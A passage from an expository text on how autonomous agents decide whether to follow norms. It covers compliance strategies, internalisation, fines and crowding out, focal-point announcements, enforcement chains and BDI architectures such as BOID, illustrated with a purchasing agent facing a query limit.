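Agents can decide in different ways whether to fulfil a norm. Many early designs used a single test, such as whether the agent would gain or lose by complying, or how likely it was to be caught violating the norm. *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno) objects that such tests are too specific to cover the ways autonomous agents treat norms. *Constraining autonomy through norms* (Luck, d'Inverno and López y López, 2002) had proposed a set of strategies instead, and López y López's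 thesis describes nine strategies.

Suppose the operator adds a fine of 500 euros for exceeding the limit and a small discount on fees for staying within it. Staying within the limit would prevent the purchasing agent from catching short-lived bargains, a goal it gives an importance of 6. The fine would use up money it needs for an urgent order of seals (importance 8), and the discount would help it build up spare stock (importance 3). The last two columns of the table show its decision under each strategy, first with the fine and then after the operator abolishes the fine but keeps the limit and the discount.

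| Strategy | What the agent considers | With the fine | Without the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | only that the norm applies to it | accepts | accepts |
| Rebellious | only that it is a norm | rejects | rejects |
| Fearful | whether there is any penalty | accepts | rejects |
| Greedy | whether there is any reward | accepts | accepts |
| Pressured | goals the fine would hinder (8) against goals the limit would hinder (6) | accepts | rejects |
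| Opportunistic | goals the discount would help (3) against goals the limit would hinder (6) | rejects | rejects |
| Simple imitation | what another buyer did | copies it | copies it |
| Reasoned imitation | whether others who complied got the reward and others who violated got the penalty | accepts if they did | cannot be used, as it needs both a penalty and a reward |
| Reciprocation | whether those who benefit from the limit have followed norms that benefited this agent | accepts if they have | accepts if they have |

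The fearful and greedy strategies ignore whether the penalty or reward matters to the agent. A fearful agent would obey a rule whose only penalty was exclusion from a party it did not want to attend. As Lopez y Lopez points out, a mother who promises spinach pie for a tidy room gives no incentive to a child who dislikes spinach. The pressured and opportunistic strategies take this into account.

These two strategies give odd results when the agent gives up nothing by following a norm. The purchasing agent that never needs more than 40 queries a minute complies with the limit anyway. But under the pressured strategy, it rejects the limit unless the fine would hinder one of its goals.

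Agents can also combine strategies. A selfish agent accepts a norm if either the pressured or the opportunistic strategy gives it enough reason. (Lopez y Lopez's formal definition joins the two conditions with "and", which would require both, but her explanation in words requires only one.) The agent does not add the two reasons together. If the fine would hinder goals worth 5 and the discount would help goals worth 5, neither outweighs the bargains, which are worth 6, so the agent rejects a limit that it would accept if it could add them. Under simple imitation, as formally defined, an agent may accept a norm if any other agent has complied with it, and may reject the norm if any other agent has violated it. In a market with both kinds of buyer, the strategy therefore permits either decision. Lopez y Lopez suggests that an agent could follow the majority instead.

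Once the agent has decided, it has to revise its other goals. The model does this in one step:

new goals = (old goals ∪ *A*) \ (*B* ∪ *C* ∪ *D*)

*A* contains what the accepted norms require. The agent removes *B*, the goals that conflict with those requirements; *C*, the goals that the rewards will achieve for it; and *D*, the goals that the penalties for rejected norms will make impossible. If the purchasing agent accepts the limit, it adds the goal of staying under 100 and gives up short-lived bargains. If it rejects the limit, it keeps the bargains but gives up the order of seals. López y López and colleagues assume for simplicity that every violator is penalized, so the agent gives up the seals at once, even if the operator would never have caught it. The formula also does not restore the search for bargains if the operator later lifts the limit.

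Lopez y Lopez tested some of the strategies in simulated societies with ten goals and ten norms, running each test for 500 steps. She varied the share of norms that conflicted with the agents' goals from none to all. When all members of a society used the same strategy, rebellious agents achieved the fewest of their own goals, and social agents achieved more than selfish ones. Agents that were social towards harmless norms and selfish towards conflicting ones also did better than agents that were selfish throughout.

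These results largely follow from the design. Each norm had beneficiaries whose goals depended on other agents' compliance, so when everyone complied, everyone received this help. Comparing whole societies does not show that a single social agent among selfish ones would do well for itself.

### Obedience and other motives

A pressured agent that fears for its seals does what the operator requires, but Castelfranchi thinks that those who issue norms ideally want something else. His argument starts with goal-adoption, which he defines as follows:

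Goal-adopt(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-Goal*x*(*p*, Bel*x*(Goal*y*(*p*)))

R-Goal stands for a relative goal. The formula means that *x* wants *p* because *x* believes that *y* wants *p*, and only while *x* believes this. Castelfranchi notes that the formula might also cover imitation. If one buyer wants the last bearing in stock, a second buyer could want it for that reason and try to get it first. To exclude this, he suggests making *x*'s goal that *y* should obtain *p*. An agent that adopts the first buyer's goal would then help that buyer get the bearing.

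People occasionally adopt each other's goals out of altruism, but more often they expect something in return, as in Adam Smith's example of the butcher and the baker, who provide dinner out of regard for their own interest. Cheating can be rational in such exchanges. Castelfranchi distinguishes them from strict cooperation, where two agents need each other to reach the same goal, so cheating would defeat the cheater's own purpose. A large market is not cooperative in this strict sense, because although all the buyers want the servers to keep running, the servers can cope with one buyer that cheats.

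Adhesion is a stronger form of goal-adoption in which *y* also wants *x* to adopt the goal, and *x* adopts it partly because it knows this. Suppose a seller never mentions its slow connection, but the purchasing agent notices and sends it fewer queries. The agent has adopted the seller's goal without adhesion, because the seller didn't ask it to. When the operator announces the limit, it wants traders to adopt the limit as a goal, and an agent that does so partly for that reason adheres to the operator's request.

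Adhesion covers favours and prayers as well as orders, and Castelfranchi distinguishes these by the motive the speaker expects. A general wants soldiers to carry out an order because it is an order from the right person, not because they like him, fear him or agree with his plan. Similarly, someone who issues a norm wants its subjects to follow it out of respect for the authority and its norms. Castelfranchi calls this obedience, and in his view accidental conformity does not satisfy a norm.

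To explain why motives matter, he gives the example of a pregnant woman on a bus who believes she has a right to a passenger's seat. If the passenger gets up because the bus has reached his stop, she gets the seat but he has not acknowledged her right. If he gives it up out of pity, he treats her as weak, and she owes him gratitude. If he gives it up because it is her right, she owes him nothing. The passenger makes the same movement in all three cases, but each case leaves the two people in a different relation and creates different expectations about the next journey.

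The acceptance rule of Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum can cover obedience if the goal *p* that the norm serves is the goal of respecting the market's rules. But the acceptance rule then explains much less, because an agent with this goal would accept every rule it recognised as the market's. It also doesn't explain how the agent came to have the goal.

Castelfranchi also argues that norms are more than incentives. An authority attaches a sanction to a norm in case someone violates it, but it neither wants nor expects violations. He sees punishment mainly as a message that the community has noticed the act and disapproves of it, which teaches people to value the norm itself. He finds this paradoxical, because people use sanctions to teach one another to obey for reasons other than avoiding sanctions. He also points out that blame depends on whether the violator could have acted otherwise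 and could have understood the consequences, which cannot be inferred from the size of a penalty.

The distinction between a fine and a fee supports him. If the operator charged 500 euros for each minute in which a buyer sent more than 100 queries, a buyer that paid would be buying a service and doing nothing wrong. If the operator instead prohibits the extra queries and fines violators 500 euros, the payments look the same, but the buyer has broken a rule. A norm is therefore different from its sanction, even if some agents treat them as the same.

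His claim about the ideal motive is less well supported. It is a theoretical account of human norms, and he does not measure how often people obey out of respect. Not all authorities want this kind of obedience. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit only because of the cameras still does everything traffic law requires.

### Does the motive matter if the conduct is right?

A market operator may reasonably reply that it cares only about the number of queries, since eighty queries a minute put the same load on its servers whether the buyer respects the rules or fears a fine. The operator also cannot observe motives, and it would be strange to penalise a compliant program for them. Lopez y Lopez's simulations similarly count the goals that agents achieve and the norms they fulfil, so a social agent and a pressured agent that fulfil the same norm get the same score.

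But motives help to predict conduct when circumstances change. In the table above, the social and pressured agents both accept the limit while there is a fine, but only the social agent accepts it afterwards. The pressured agent may also change its mind while the fine is still in place. If a bankrupt seller offers its stock at half price for ten minutes, the importance of short-lived bargains might rise from 6 to 9. This would exceed the 8 that the agent gives to the seals, so the agent would break the limit. Other buyers will probably want to check prices more often during those ten minutes, when the operator most needs them to hold back.

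Purely instrumental compliance is therefore fragile, but how fragile depends on the agent's goal. A buyer that complies to keep its account will be reliable for years if it cannot do business without the market. Compliance based on respect for authority can also fail. An agent that respects the operator might stop obeying if it learned that the operator secretly exempts its friends, while a buyer that only fears a fine would have no reason to change. So even an operator that cares only about conduct has a practical reason to ask why agents comply.

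Neumann (2010) writes in *Norm Internalisation in Human and Artificial Intelligence* that, in the human sciences, internalisation distinguishes regulation by norms from mere coercion. On this view, a market in which every buyer complied only from fear would not be regulating its members by norms. This seems too strict, because even frightened buyers can recognise the limit as a rule that the operator was entitled to make. But it explains why many researchers want agents to have some reason to comply that doesn't depend on being watched.

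### Making the norm one's own

An agent internalises a norm when it comes to have its own goal of doing what the norm requires. Acceptance makes the agent's goal depend on the norm being in force. If *q* is what the norm requires, such as querying slowly, one can write internalisation in similar notation:

Bel*x*(*N* requires *q*) ∧ Bel*x*(*q* serves *p*) ∧ Goal*x*(*p*) → Goal*x*(*q*)

Here the required conduct serves the agent's goal directly, whereas in the acceptance rule the goal is served by fulfilling the norm. Suppose the purchasing agent slows down because of the limit and then finds that sellers answer slower buyers more fully. It now wants to query slowly to get complete answers, and it would still have this reason if the operator repealed the limit.

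Castelfranchi has something different in mind when he writes about internalisation. He wants to explain how people acquire a lasting goal of obeying norms and respecting authority, without expecting any further benefit. An agent that has internalised a norm in this sense does not care about slow querying as such. It would query at any speed the market's rules allowed. The two kinds of internalisation look the same until the operator changes something. The table compares them with acceptance from fear of a fine, for an agent that now sends 80 queries a minute:

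| Change | Agent that fears the fine | Agent that wants to query slowly | Agent that respects the market's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator abolishes the fine but keeps the limit | returns to 240 | stays at 80 | stays at 80 |
| The operator lowers the limit to 60 and keeps the fine | slows to 60 | stays at 80 and violates the limit | slows to 60 |
| The operator repeals the limit | returns to 240 | stays at 80 | returns to 240 |

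As the first row shows, the main benefit of internalisation is that agents keep complying without enforcement. *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) says that internalisation takes fewer resources than social control and is more reliable. Castelfranchi's reason is that people can hardly hide from themselves, so someone who blames herself for violations is always observed and always punished. Those who adopt a norm as a rule for everyone also want others to follow it, so they watch for violations, object to them and teach the norm to newcomers. This spares the authority some of that work.

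Internalisation might also explain why people cooperate when no one is looking. Reciprocity and punishment work only if the group knows what each member did. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) suggest that people keep cooperating unobserved because they internalise what most of their group does, even when it harms them individually. In *Conditions and Effects of Norm Internalization*, Batzke and Ernst (2023) simulated a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Agents generally internalised norms more easily when their partners cooperated, and internalisation in turn encouraged compliance. Simulations like this show that a proposed mechanism can work, but not how often it operates in people.

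The same mechanism can also sustain bad conduct. An agent that internalises whatever the majority does will learn to exceed the limit in a market where most buyers exceed it. An agent that respects the market's rules instead follows the operator, even when the majority has good reason to object. If the operator bans price comparisons to protect a favoured seller, this agent will stop comparing prices unless it first checks whether the operator was entitled to make the rule.

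The second and third rows of the table show the problem with internalising only the conduct. After the operator lowers the limit, the agent that wants slow querying becomes a violator, although its behaviour has not changed. After the repeal, it misses bargains that it could now lawfully catch. It would adjust if it also accepted the new limit as a norm, so the danger is greatest for agents that have stopped attending to the rule. Internalisation need not go that far. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues argue in *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization* (2015) that it comes in different types and degrees.

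Habit raises the same problem. Castelfranchi observes that a driver who stops at a red light usually brakes by routine, without thinking about the law or deciding to obey it, which saves time and effort. If an ambulance comes up behind her with its siren on, she remembers that crossing is prohibited and decides to cross anyway to let it pass. Her routine works well because she can interrupt it and think about the norm again. A purchasing agent could likewise keep to 80 queries a minute without deliberating each time, provided that a change on the rules page made it reconsider.

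## What sanctions and shared expectations add

An operator cannot count on every trader to follow its rules for their own sake. It can still give traders a reason to comply, either by penalising violations or by changing what each trader expects the others to do.

### The arithmetic of a fine

Suppose the purchasing agent gains 40 credits in bargains from each minute it exceeds the query limit, and the operator fines it 200 credits for each violation detected. If the agent expects detection with probability *d*, its expected fine per violation is 200*d* credits. An agent that cares only about credits complies when this fine is more than 40, which requires *d* to be above 0.2. If *d* is 0.1, the expected fine is 20 credits, so the agent still gains 20 credits on average from each violation.

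Some agents also care about following the norm itself, which is part of why Castelfranchi refused to reduce norms to incentives. Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to this, measured in credits. With *F* for the fine and *g* for the gain, the agent complies when

*dF* + *w* > *g*

At detection 0.1 this becomes 20 + *w* > 40, so *w* must exceed 20.

| Detection probability | Expected fine | Weight the agent must give to the norm |
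|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | more than 40 |
| 0.05 | 10 | more than 30 |
| 0.1 | 20 | more than 20 |
| 0.2 | 40 | anything above 0 |
| 0.3 | 60 | none |

Doubling the fine deters an agent that considers only average outcomes as much as doubling the detection rate does, and it costs the operator much less. But the operator can collect only the money it can reach. If that is just the firm's deposit of 100 credits, a fine of 1,000 deters no more than a fine of 100, and the probability of detection must exceed 0.4 to deter a violation.

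If the operator also fines compliant agents by mistake, with probability *e*, complying no longer avoids the whole expected fine, and the deterrent shrinks to (*d* − *e*)*F*. With a detection probability of 0.25 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1, a fine of 200 gives a deterrent of only 30, which is less than the agent's gain.

In all these sums, *d* is the agent's own estimate, which may be well above or below the true detection rate.

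### Will the authority act?

So far we have treated detection and punishment as chance events, but in practice somebody decides whether to punish, and an agent may be able to predict the decision. Boella and van der Torre build a model on this idea in *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*. The agent attributes beliefs, desires and goals to the authority, and works out how the authority would react to each action the agent might take.

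In their definition, an agent believes that it has an obligation backed by a sanction when it believes six things. For the query limit they are:

1. While the agent is connected, the operator wants it to stay within the limit.
2. If the agent exceeds the limit, the operator will want to count this as a violation.
3. Other things equal, the operator would rather there were no violations.
4. If the operator counts something as a violation, it will want to fine the agent.
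5. Other things equal, the operator would rather not fine anyone.
6. The agent itself does not want to pay a fine.

The third and fifth beliefs explain why the agent doesn't expect random fines. The operator has a reason to avoid imposing a fine, and only a violation gives it a stronger reason to impose one.

Suppose the agent would rather not slow down, but cares more about avoiding the fine. It predicts that if it slows down, the operator will do nothing, and only its wish to query quickly will go unfulfilled. It also predicts that if it carries on, the operator will notice, declare a violation and fine it, so it slows down. Boella and van der Torre give an example of this form, in which the agent complies only because it fears the sanction.

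Because the model separates the violation from the sanction, it can also describe an agent that expects to violate a norm without being punished. The operator may not see the excess queries, or may see them and decide that they don't count as a violation. It may also declare a violation but not impose the fine. In a 2008 tutorial, Boella, Grossi and van der Torre add the case in which the sanction is imposed but is smaller than the profit. Some agents can also make themselves immune to punishment. Boella and van der Torre point out that an agent could do this by getting itself elected to parliament, since in some countries the authorities cannot punish members of parliament.

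The agent ranks its desires and checks which ones each option would leave unfulfilled. The model has no probabilities, so it cannot represent an agent that complies at a detection rate of 0.3 and violates at 0.1. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a design by Fagundes and colleagues in which agents compare the expected value of conforming with that of violating, given the chance of detection. An operator would want a model to include both the comparison and the chance of detection, since the probability of a fine depends partly on the operator's own choices and the agents know this.

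### Designing rules for agents that will react to them

An operator can choose its rules by predicting what self-interested agents would do under them. Economists call this mechanism design. *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, by Bulling and Dastani, applies it to norms. The designer writes "counts-as" rules, which label states as violations, and sanction rules, which attach consequences to the labels. For example, parking without paying counts as a parking violation, and a parking violation leads to a fine of 50 euros.

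The designer also specifies which behaviour is desirable for each set of preferences the agents might have. The rules succeed if, for every such set, every Nash equilibrium of the resulting game produces the desired behaviour. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

The word "every" makes this a demanding test. Suppose two buyers can each query either slowly enough to stay within the limit or fast. If only one is fast, the slow one finds all the bargains gone. If both are fast, they clog the servers and do worse than if both were slow. In the table, the first number in each pair is the first buyer's payoff. The fine is again 200, and the last two columns subtract its expected value from a fast buyer's payoff.

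| First buyer, second buyer | No fine | Fine, detection 0.1 | Fine, detection 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow, slow | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| slow, fast | 0, 60 | 0, 40 | 0, 10 |
| fast, slow | 60, 0 | 40, 0 | 10, 0 |
| fast, fast | 40, 40 | 20, 20 | −10, −10 |

Without a fine, each buyer does better by being fast whatever the other does, so both are fast. At a detection rate of 0.25, each does better by being slow whatever the other does, so the rule succeeds. At a rate of 0.1 there are two equilibria, one with both buyers slow and one with both fast, and in either one neither buyer gains by changing speed alone. The rule then fails by Bulling and Dastani's standard, although the buyers may well comply.

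Checking a set of rules this way is computationally hard. A computer has to search the combinations of strategies for an equilibrium with the wrong outcome, and confirming that a combination is an equilibrium requires searching each agent's alternatives as well. Determining whether any successful set of rules exists adds a third search. In *Norm-based mechanism design*, Bulling and Dastani (2016) place the checking problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and the existence problem at the third. Most computer scientists believe that problems at these levels are harder than NP-complete problems, which include Shoham and Tennenholtz's problem of finding a useful social law.

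Two features of the framework limit its use to an operator. The framework sanctions every violation, so an uncertain fine has to be modelled as a certain one of the same average size, as in the table. A sanction can also change almost any fact the agents care about. In Bulling and Dastani's worked example, the sanction makes two of the four joint actions impossible, which is closer to regimentation than to a fine. They suggest restricting the facts that norms can alter, which would make the designer's powers weaker and more natural.

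### The day-care fines

All of this assumes that a fine does not change *w*. The best-known evidence against that assumption comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came after closing time at 4 p.m. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, had assistants count late pickups for four weeks in 1998. Six randomly chosen centres then posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. After twelve weeks the centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the assistants kept counting for another four weeks.

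| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine seems to have worked for a few days. The average fell to 6.5 in the first week, then climbed for three weeks and stayed high.

The inequality above reproduces this pattern if a fine lowers the weight that people give to the norm. Suppose a trader gives the norm a weight *w* of 45, which outweighs a gain of 40 without any fine. The operator then introduces a fine with an expected cost of 20, and the trader starts to treat extra queries as something it can buy. If *w* drops to 15, the weight and the expected fine add up to only 35, so the trader violates the norm. When the operator abolishes the fine, *w* stays at 15 and the trader has even less reason to comply. Economists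 call this loss of an existing motive crowding out.

Gneezy and Rustichini discuss this reading, in which parents stopped seeing the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse and began to see it as a service with a price. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve the norm. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would expel a child whose parents were late too often. On this account, they inferred from the small fine that the manager was lenient and that nothing worse was coming. In terms of the inequality, *w* stayed the same and the expected penalty fell. This explanation accounts more easily for what happened after the fine ended, since parents still knew what they had learned about the manager. The crowding-out explanation needs the extra assumption that a service once sold remains a commodity even at a price of zero. Gneezy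 and Rustichini concluded that their data could not refute either explanation.

A third possibility is that parents responded to one another. Once one parent is late, the teacher has to stay anyway, so another late parent adds almost no burden. The fine may have tipped the centres from a state in which few parents were late to one in which many were.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'* (2005), which Econlib quotes, he complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment in ten centres whose managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reports the same rise in lateness, and a further rise after the fine was removed. Lateness increased most among the families who had been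 late most often before the fine.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Is a Fine Still a Price*. They described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked them how late they would be. Fines reduced the lateness people anticipated, and their moral concerns did not shift as the crowding-out account predicts. In the 2020 version, Metcalf and colleagues add that respondents went back to their earlier answers when the fine ended. The researchers acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment. People who imagine a fine may also report how they think it ought to affect them.

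So a small fine can backfire, but it is unclear how often or why. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Their result is mainly a warning to an operator whose traders already restrain themselves and whose planned fine is too small to replace that restraint. Attaching a fine to a rule will not make the purchasing agent's program respect the rule less, but it might have that effect on the program's owner, who could then tell the program to treat the fine as one more cost.

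### Two formats and an announcement

At a detection rate of 0.1, the two buyers in the earlier game would comply if each expected the other to. The fine gives them no basis for predicting what the other will do, but an announcement might.

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who need to coordinate without talking often do so by choosing whatever seems most conspicuous. When he asked people where they would meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place, many chose Grand Central Station. He called such solutions focal points. The legal scholar Richard McAdams argues in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) that laws can also create focal points. He imagines a bystander who steps into a busy junction and starts directing traffic. The bystander has no authority and cannot punish anyone, but drivers who want to avoid a crash will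 follow the signals because they expect other drivers to do the same.

Suppose a buyer and a seller must each choose a data format for their orders. Each gains 4 credits if both use format A and 5 if both use format B. If they choose differently, the order fails and neither gains anything. If an agent believes the other will choose A with probability *p*, its expected gain is 4*p* from A and 5(1 − *p*) from B. A is better when 4*p* > 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 5/9, or about 0.56.

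| Probability that the other agent chooses A | Average gain from A | Average gain from B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | B |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 | A |

Suppose the operator announces that orders should use format A, and each agent's estimate of *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Both now choose A, although the operator has threatened no fine and the payoffs have not changed. The belief also proves correct, and once both agents use A, neither gains by switching alone.

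Both agents would earn more if they used B. The operator may have picked A carelessly or because it is easier to log, but the agents will still follow if they expect each other to. An announcement can therefore keep a whole market using a worse convention. How much it changes *p* depends on the operator's record. If most traders ignored the operator's last three announcements, the fourth will not move anyone's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7.

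The economist Kaushik Basu makes the more radical claim in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) that a new law does not change what people can do or what follows when they do it. He argues that it can change behaviour only by changing what people believe others will do. If so, any outcome a law brings about was already an equilibrium that people could have reached without it.

In the game with two buyers and no fine, announcing the limit changes nothing, because each buyer does better by being fast whatever it believes about the other. With the fine and a detection rate of 0.1, a buyer that expects the other to be slow with probability *q* gains 50*q* by being slow and 40*q* + 20(1 − *q*) by being fast, so it does better to be slow when *q* is above 2/3. A fine that is too weak to secure compliance by itself can therefore be enough if the operator also persuades traders that most of the others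 will comply.

### Experiments with announcements and laws

McAdams and the psychologist Janice Nadler tested the theory in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2005). In their game, each of two players could press a claim or give way. A player did best by pressing if the other gave way, but if both pressed, both did badly. Coordinating in this game is harder than agreeing on a format, because each player wants the other to yield. Before choosing, the players saw a message that pointed to one of the two outcomes in which only one player pressed. The message made that outcome more likely, even though it carried no penalty.

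The message had this effect even when the players knew that a random device had selected it, so respect for an authority cannot fully explain it. A message from another participant worked significantly better than one from the random device only if that participant had earned the role by merit. The results support the example of the bystander at the junction, and suggest that a speaker's standing adds to a message's effect. They come from a laboratory game with small stakes, and the players had little reason to suspect that others would ignore the message.

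Laws may also change what people think others approve of. Roberto Galbiati, Emeric Henry, Nicolas Jacquemet and Max Lobeck used daily survey data from the United Kingdom around the start of the COVID lockdown in March 2020. *How laws affect the perception of norms* (2021) reports that the lockdown law changed what respondents thought the social norm was. The timing helps separate the law's effect from slower changes in opinion, but people also learned from the announcement how dangerous the government thought the disease was. The study measured perceptions and doesn't show that people stayed at home because of them.

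A sanction can suggest that others are not cooperating. In *Sanctions that signal* (2013), Galbiati, Karl Schlag and Joël van der Weele had people play a game in which they did well only if everyone made an effort. Some groups automatically received a sanction for low effort. In others, a participant who knew the players' earlier effort levels decided whether to impose it. Cooperative players took a deliberate sanction as bad news about their partners, which cancelled its incentive effect on them. A market operator that suddenly introduces a fine may reveal that violations are common, just as a public complaint about them would.

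### Telling everyone at once

The operator could send the buyer and the seller separate private messages asking them to use format A, but neither would know that the other had received the request. If the buyer thinks there is only an even chance that the seller has received it, and expects the seller to use B otherwise, its estimate of *p* is at most 0.5, so it will stay with B. The seller may reason the same way, and then both will use B even though both have read the request.

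A notice avoids this if it is on a page that all traders read and all know the others read. It creates common knowledge, which means everyone knows of the notice, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows that a few confirmations may not work as well. His argument also applies to the two formats. Suppose traders have always used B, and the operator privately asks the buyer to switch to A. The buyer's program automatically notifies the seller's program, and each program automatically confirms every message it receives until one goes missing. Each message has a 1% chance of going missing.

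A seller that has heard nothing uses B. If a buyer has sent its message and received no reply, either the message or the reply went missing. The message is slightly more likely to be the one lost, because a reply can only go missing if the seller sent one. The buyer therefore thinks the chance that the seller has heard is just under one half. This is less than 5/9, so the buyer uses B. If a seller has replied but received nothing further, it is slightly more likely than not that its reply went missing. In that case the buyer uses B, so the seller does too. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so the two never switch.

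The argument works here because A is the riskier format. If matching on A had a higher payoff than matching on B, the buyer could accept slightly worse than even odds. People would probably abandon this reasoning and switch after a few confirmations, so mainly programs that calculate exactly would get stuck.

Michael Chwe observes in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that firms whose products are more attractive when others also buy them tend to advertise on the most popular television programmes, even at a higher price per viewer. They seem to do this because each viewer then knows that many others have seen the advertisement. For other rules, private notice is enough. If the expected fine exceeds anything an agent could gain by speeding, it will slow down once it hears of the fine, whatever it thinks the others have heard.

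### Who fines the enforcer?

Suppose the operator hires a monitoring agent to issue the fines and pays it a flat fee. Issuing a fine takes the monitor 3 credits' worth of work. The operator reviews one case in ten and deducts 20 credits if the monitor has let a violation pass. Ignoring a violation costs the monitor 2 credits on average and saves it 3, so it issues no fines. Once traders notice, they put the probability of detection at zero, and only those that give the norm a weight above 40 still comply.

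If the operator raises the deduction to 50, ignoring a violation costs the monitor 5 credits and saves it 3, so it will do its job. But if a trader offers it 3 credits to look away, the monitor is better off accepting. Boella and van der Torre note that an agent gains from bribery whenever the bribe is smaller than the cost of complying, which for the trader is 40 credits.

The tutorial by Boella and colleagues illustrates the general problem with taxes. Citizens ought to pay them. To enforce this, the tax office ought to look for evasion, and it ought to pursue any evaders it finds. Enforcing one norm has produced two more, which the tax office could violate. A designer can make it impossible for the enforcers to neglect their duty, or appoint others to enforce against them and then face the same choice about the others. Yan and colleagues built one level of enforcement against enforcers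 into a programming language. In their example, an agent called Alice incurs a fine if she misses a deadline, unless she has an emergency. Another agent, Bob, must apply the fine within two seconds or face removal from the system.

In Boella and van der Torre's hierarchy, an authority with a duty to forbid something must issue the prohibition, recognise violations and punish them. Every authority except the highest, which nobody monitors, predicts how the one above will judge it, just as the agent at the bottom does. This leaves lower authorities some discretion. In one case, a higher authority requires a provider to let all members use its resources. The provider admits an ordinary member against its own wishes, to avoid becoming a violator, but shuts out a suspected hacker and accepts the consequences.

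Basu argues that enforcement can run in a circle. He criticises economists for treating the police and judges as machines that carry out whatever the law requires, when they are players in the same game as everyone else. A police officer enforces a law because she expects her superiors to punish her if she doesn't, and they punish her because they expect trouble from others, including ordinary citizens, if they don't. In the market, the operator reviews the monitor's work because it expects sellers to leave if the servers keep failing, and the sellers stay because they expect the operator to review that work.

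If everyone instead expects nobody to enforce the limit, that belief can also sustain itself. The monitor ignores violations because it expects no review, and traders exceed the limit because they expect no fine. The rules page may be identical in both markets. Basu uses this reasoning to explain why people can obey a law in one country and ignore an identically worded law in another.

Software changes the problem somewhat, because a program that issues fines automatically is the kind of machine that Basu accuses economists of imagining. It will not take bribes or skip work to save 3 credits. But whoever controls the program can still switch it off for a favoured trader.

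## Building agents that take in new norms while running

The purchasing agent's programmer may have finished work a year before the operator thought of limiting queries. To follow the limit, the agent must recognise a norm its programmer didn't anticipate, decide whether to accept it, and change its plans while running. Researchers have designed agents that do this since about 2000, mostly by extending the belief-desire-intention model.

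### Where a norm enters the loop

*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, describes the short cycle that a BDI agent repeats. The agent takes in new events and updates its beliefs. It then searches its library of ready-made plans for those that respond to the next event, and discards any whose conditions do not hold. It adopts one of the remaining plans as an intention, carries out a step and starts again.

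This cycle has no separate place for a norm. Each design adds one at a different point:

| Design | What a new norm changes |
|---|---|
| BOID | the rules from which the agent derives its goals |
| Normative AgentSpeak(L) | the plan library |
| Nu-BDI | the ranking of plans |
| n-BDI | the strength of the agent's desires |
| N-2APL and N-Jason | the schedule of plans |

Suppose the purchasing agent must order sixty different parts by noon, when the courier leaves. Asking forty sellers for the price of each part takes 2,400 queries, or ten minutes at 240 a minute. The agent starts at 11:48. At 11:50, when it still has 1,920 queries to send, the operator announces the limit of 100 a minute and a fine for exceeding it. The agent could now do one of three things:

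| Option | Queries a minute | Finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with all forty sellers | 240 | 11:58 | on time at the best prices, but violates the limit |
| Slow down and ask all forty | 96 | 12:10 | complies, but misses the courier |
| Slow down and ask only ten | 96 | 11:55 | complies and is on time, but pays more |

### A fixed order of priority

BOID, which Jan Broersen and colleagues presented in 2001, stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. It represents all four as if-then rules. For example, an obligation to paint wooden fences white becomes "if it is a fence and it is made of wood, then it is white". The agent applies every rule whose conditions its facts satisfy, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. If two rules have contradictory conclusions, the agent follows the one with the higher priority. A planner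 then works out how to achieve the result.

The purchasing agent might have these three rules:

- Belief: if the operator has posted a limit, the limit is in force.
- Obligation: if the limit is in force, query slowly.
- Intention: if a search is under way, query fast.

If obligations rank above intentions, the agent concludes that it will query slowly, which blocks the third rule. If intentions rank higher, it continues at 240. Beliefs usually rank above the rest, which stops an agent from concluding that no limit is in force because it would like to query fast. Yan and colleagues describe agents that put obligations first as socially responsible and those that put desires first as selfish.

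The programmer must set the order before any norm arrives. Criado, Argente and colleagues object in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments* that a BOID agent therefore cannot decide whether to follow a norm according to its circumstances. An agent that always puts obligations first will miss the courier whether the parts are spare stock or a hospital needs them that afternoon. The programmer could give the hospital's orders a higher priority, but would have to anticipate them.

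BOID has had little practical use. Meneguzzi and colleagues blame the lack of a robust implementation, the computing time that richer rule languages need, and the difficulty of predicting how rules will interact when there are many of them. Computing time need not be a problem if the rules are simple. Governatori and Rotolo built a related system on defeasible rules and proved that an agent can derive what it believes, intends and is obliged to do in linear time, so doubling the number of rules roughly doubles the computing time. However, their rules cannot contain variables, so an agent would need a separate rule for every seller and every query rate.

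### Removing plans, then ranking them

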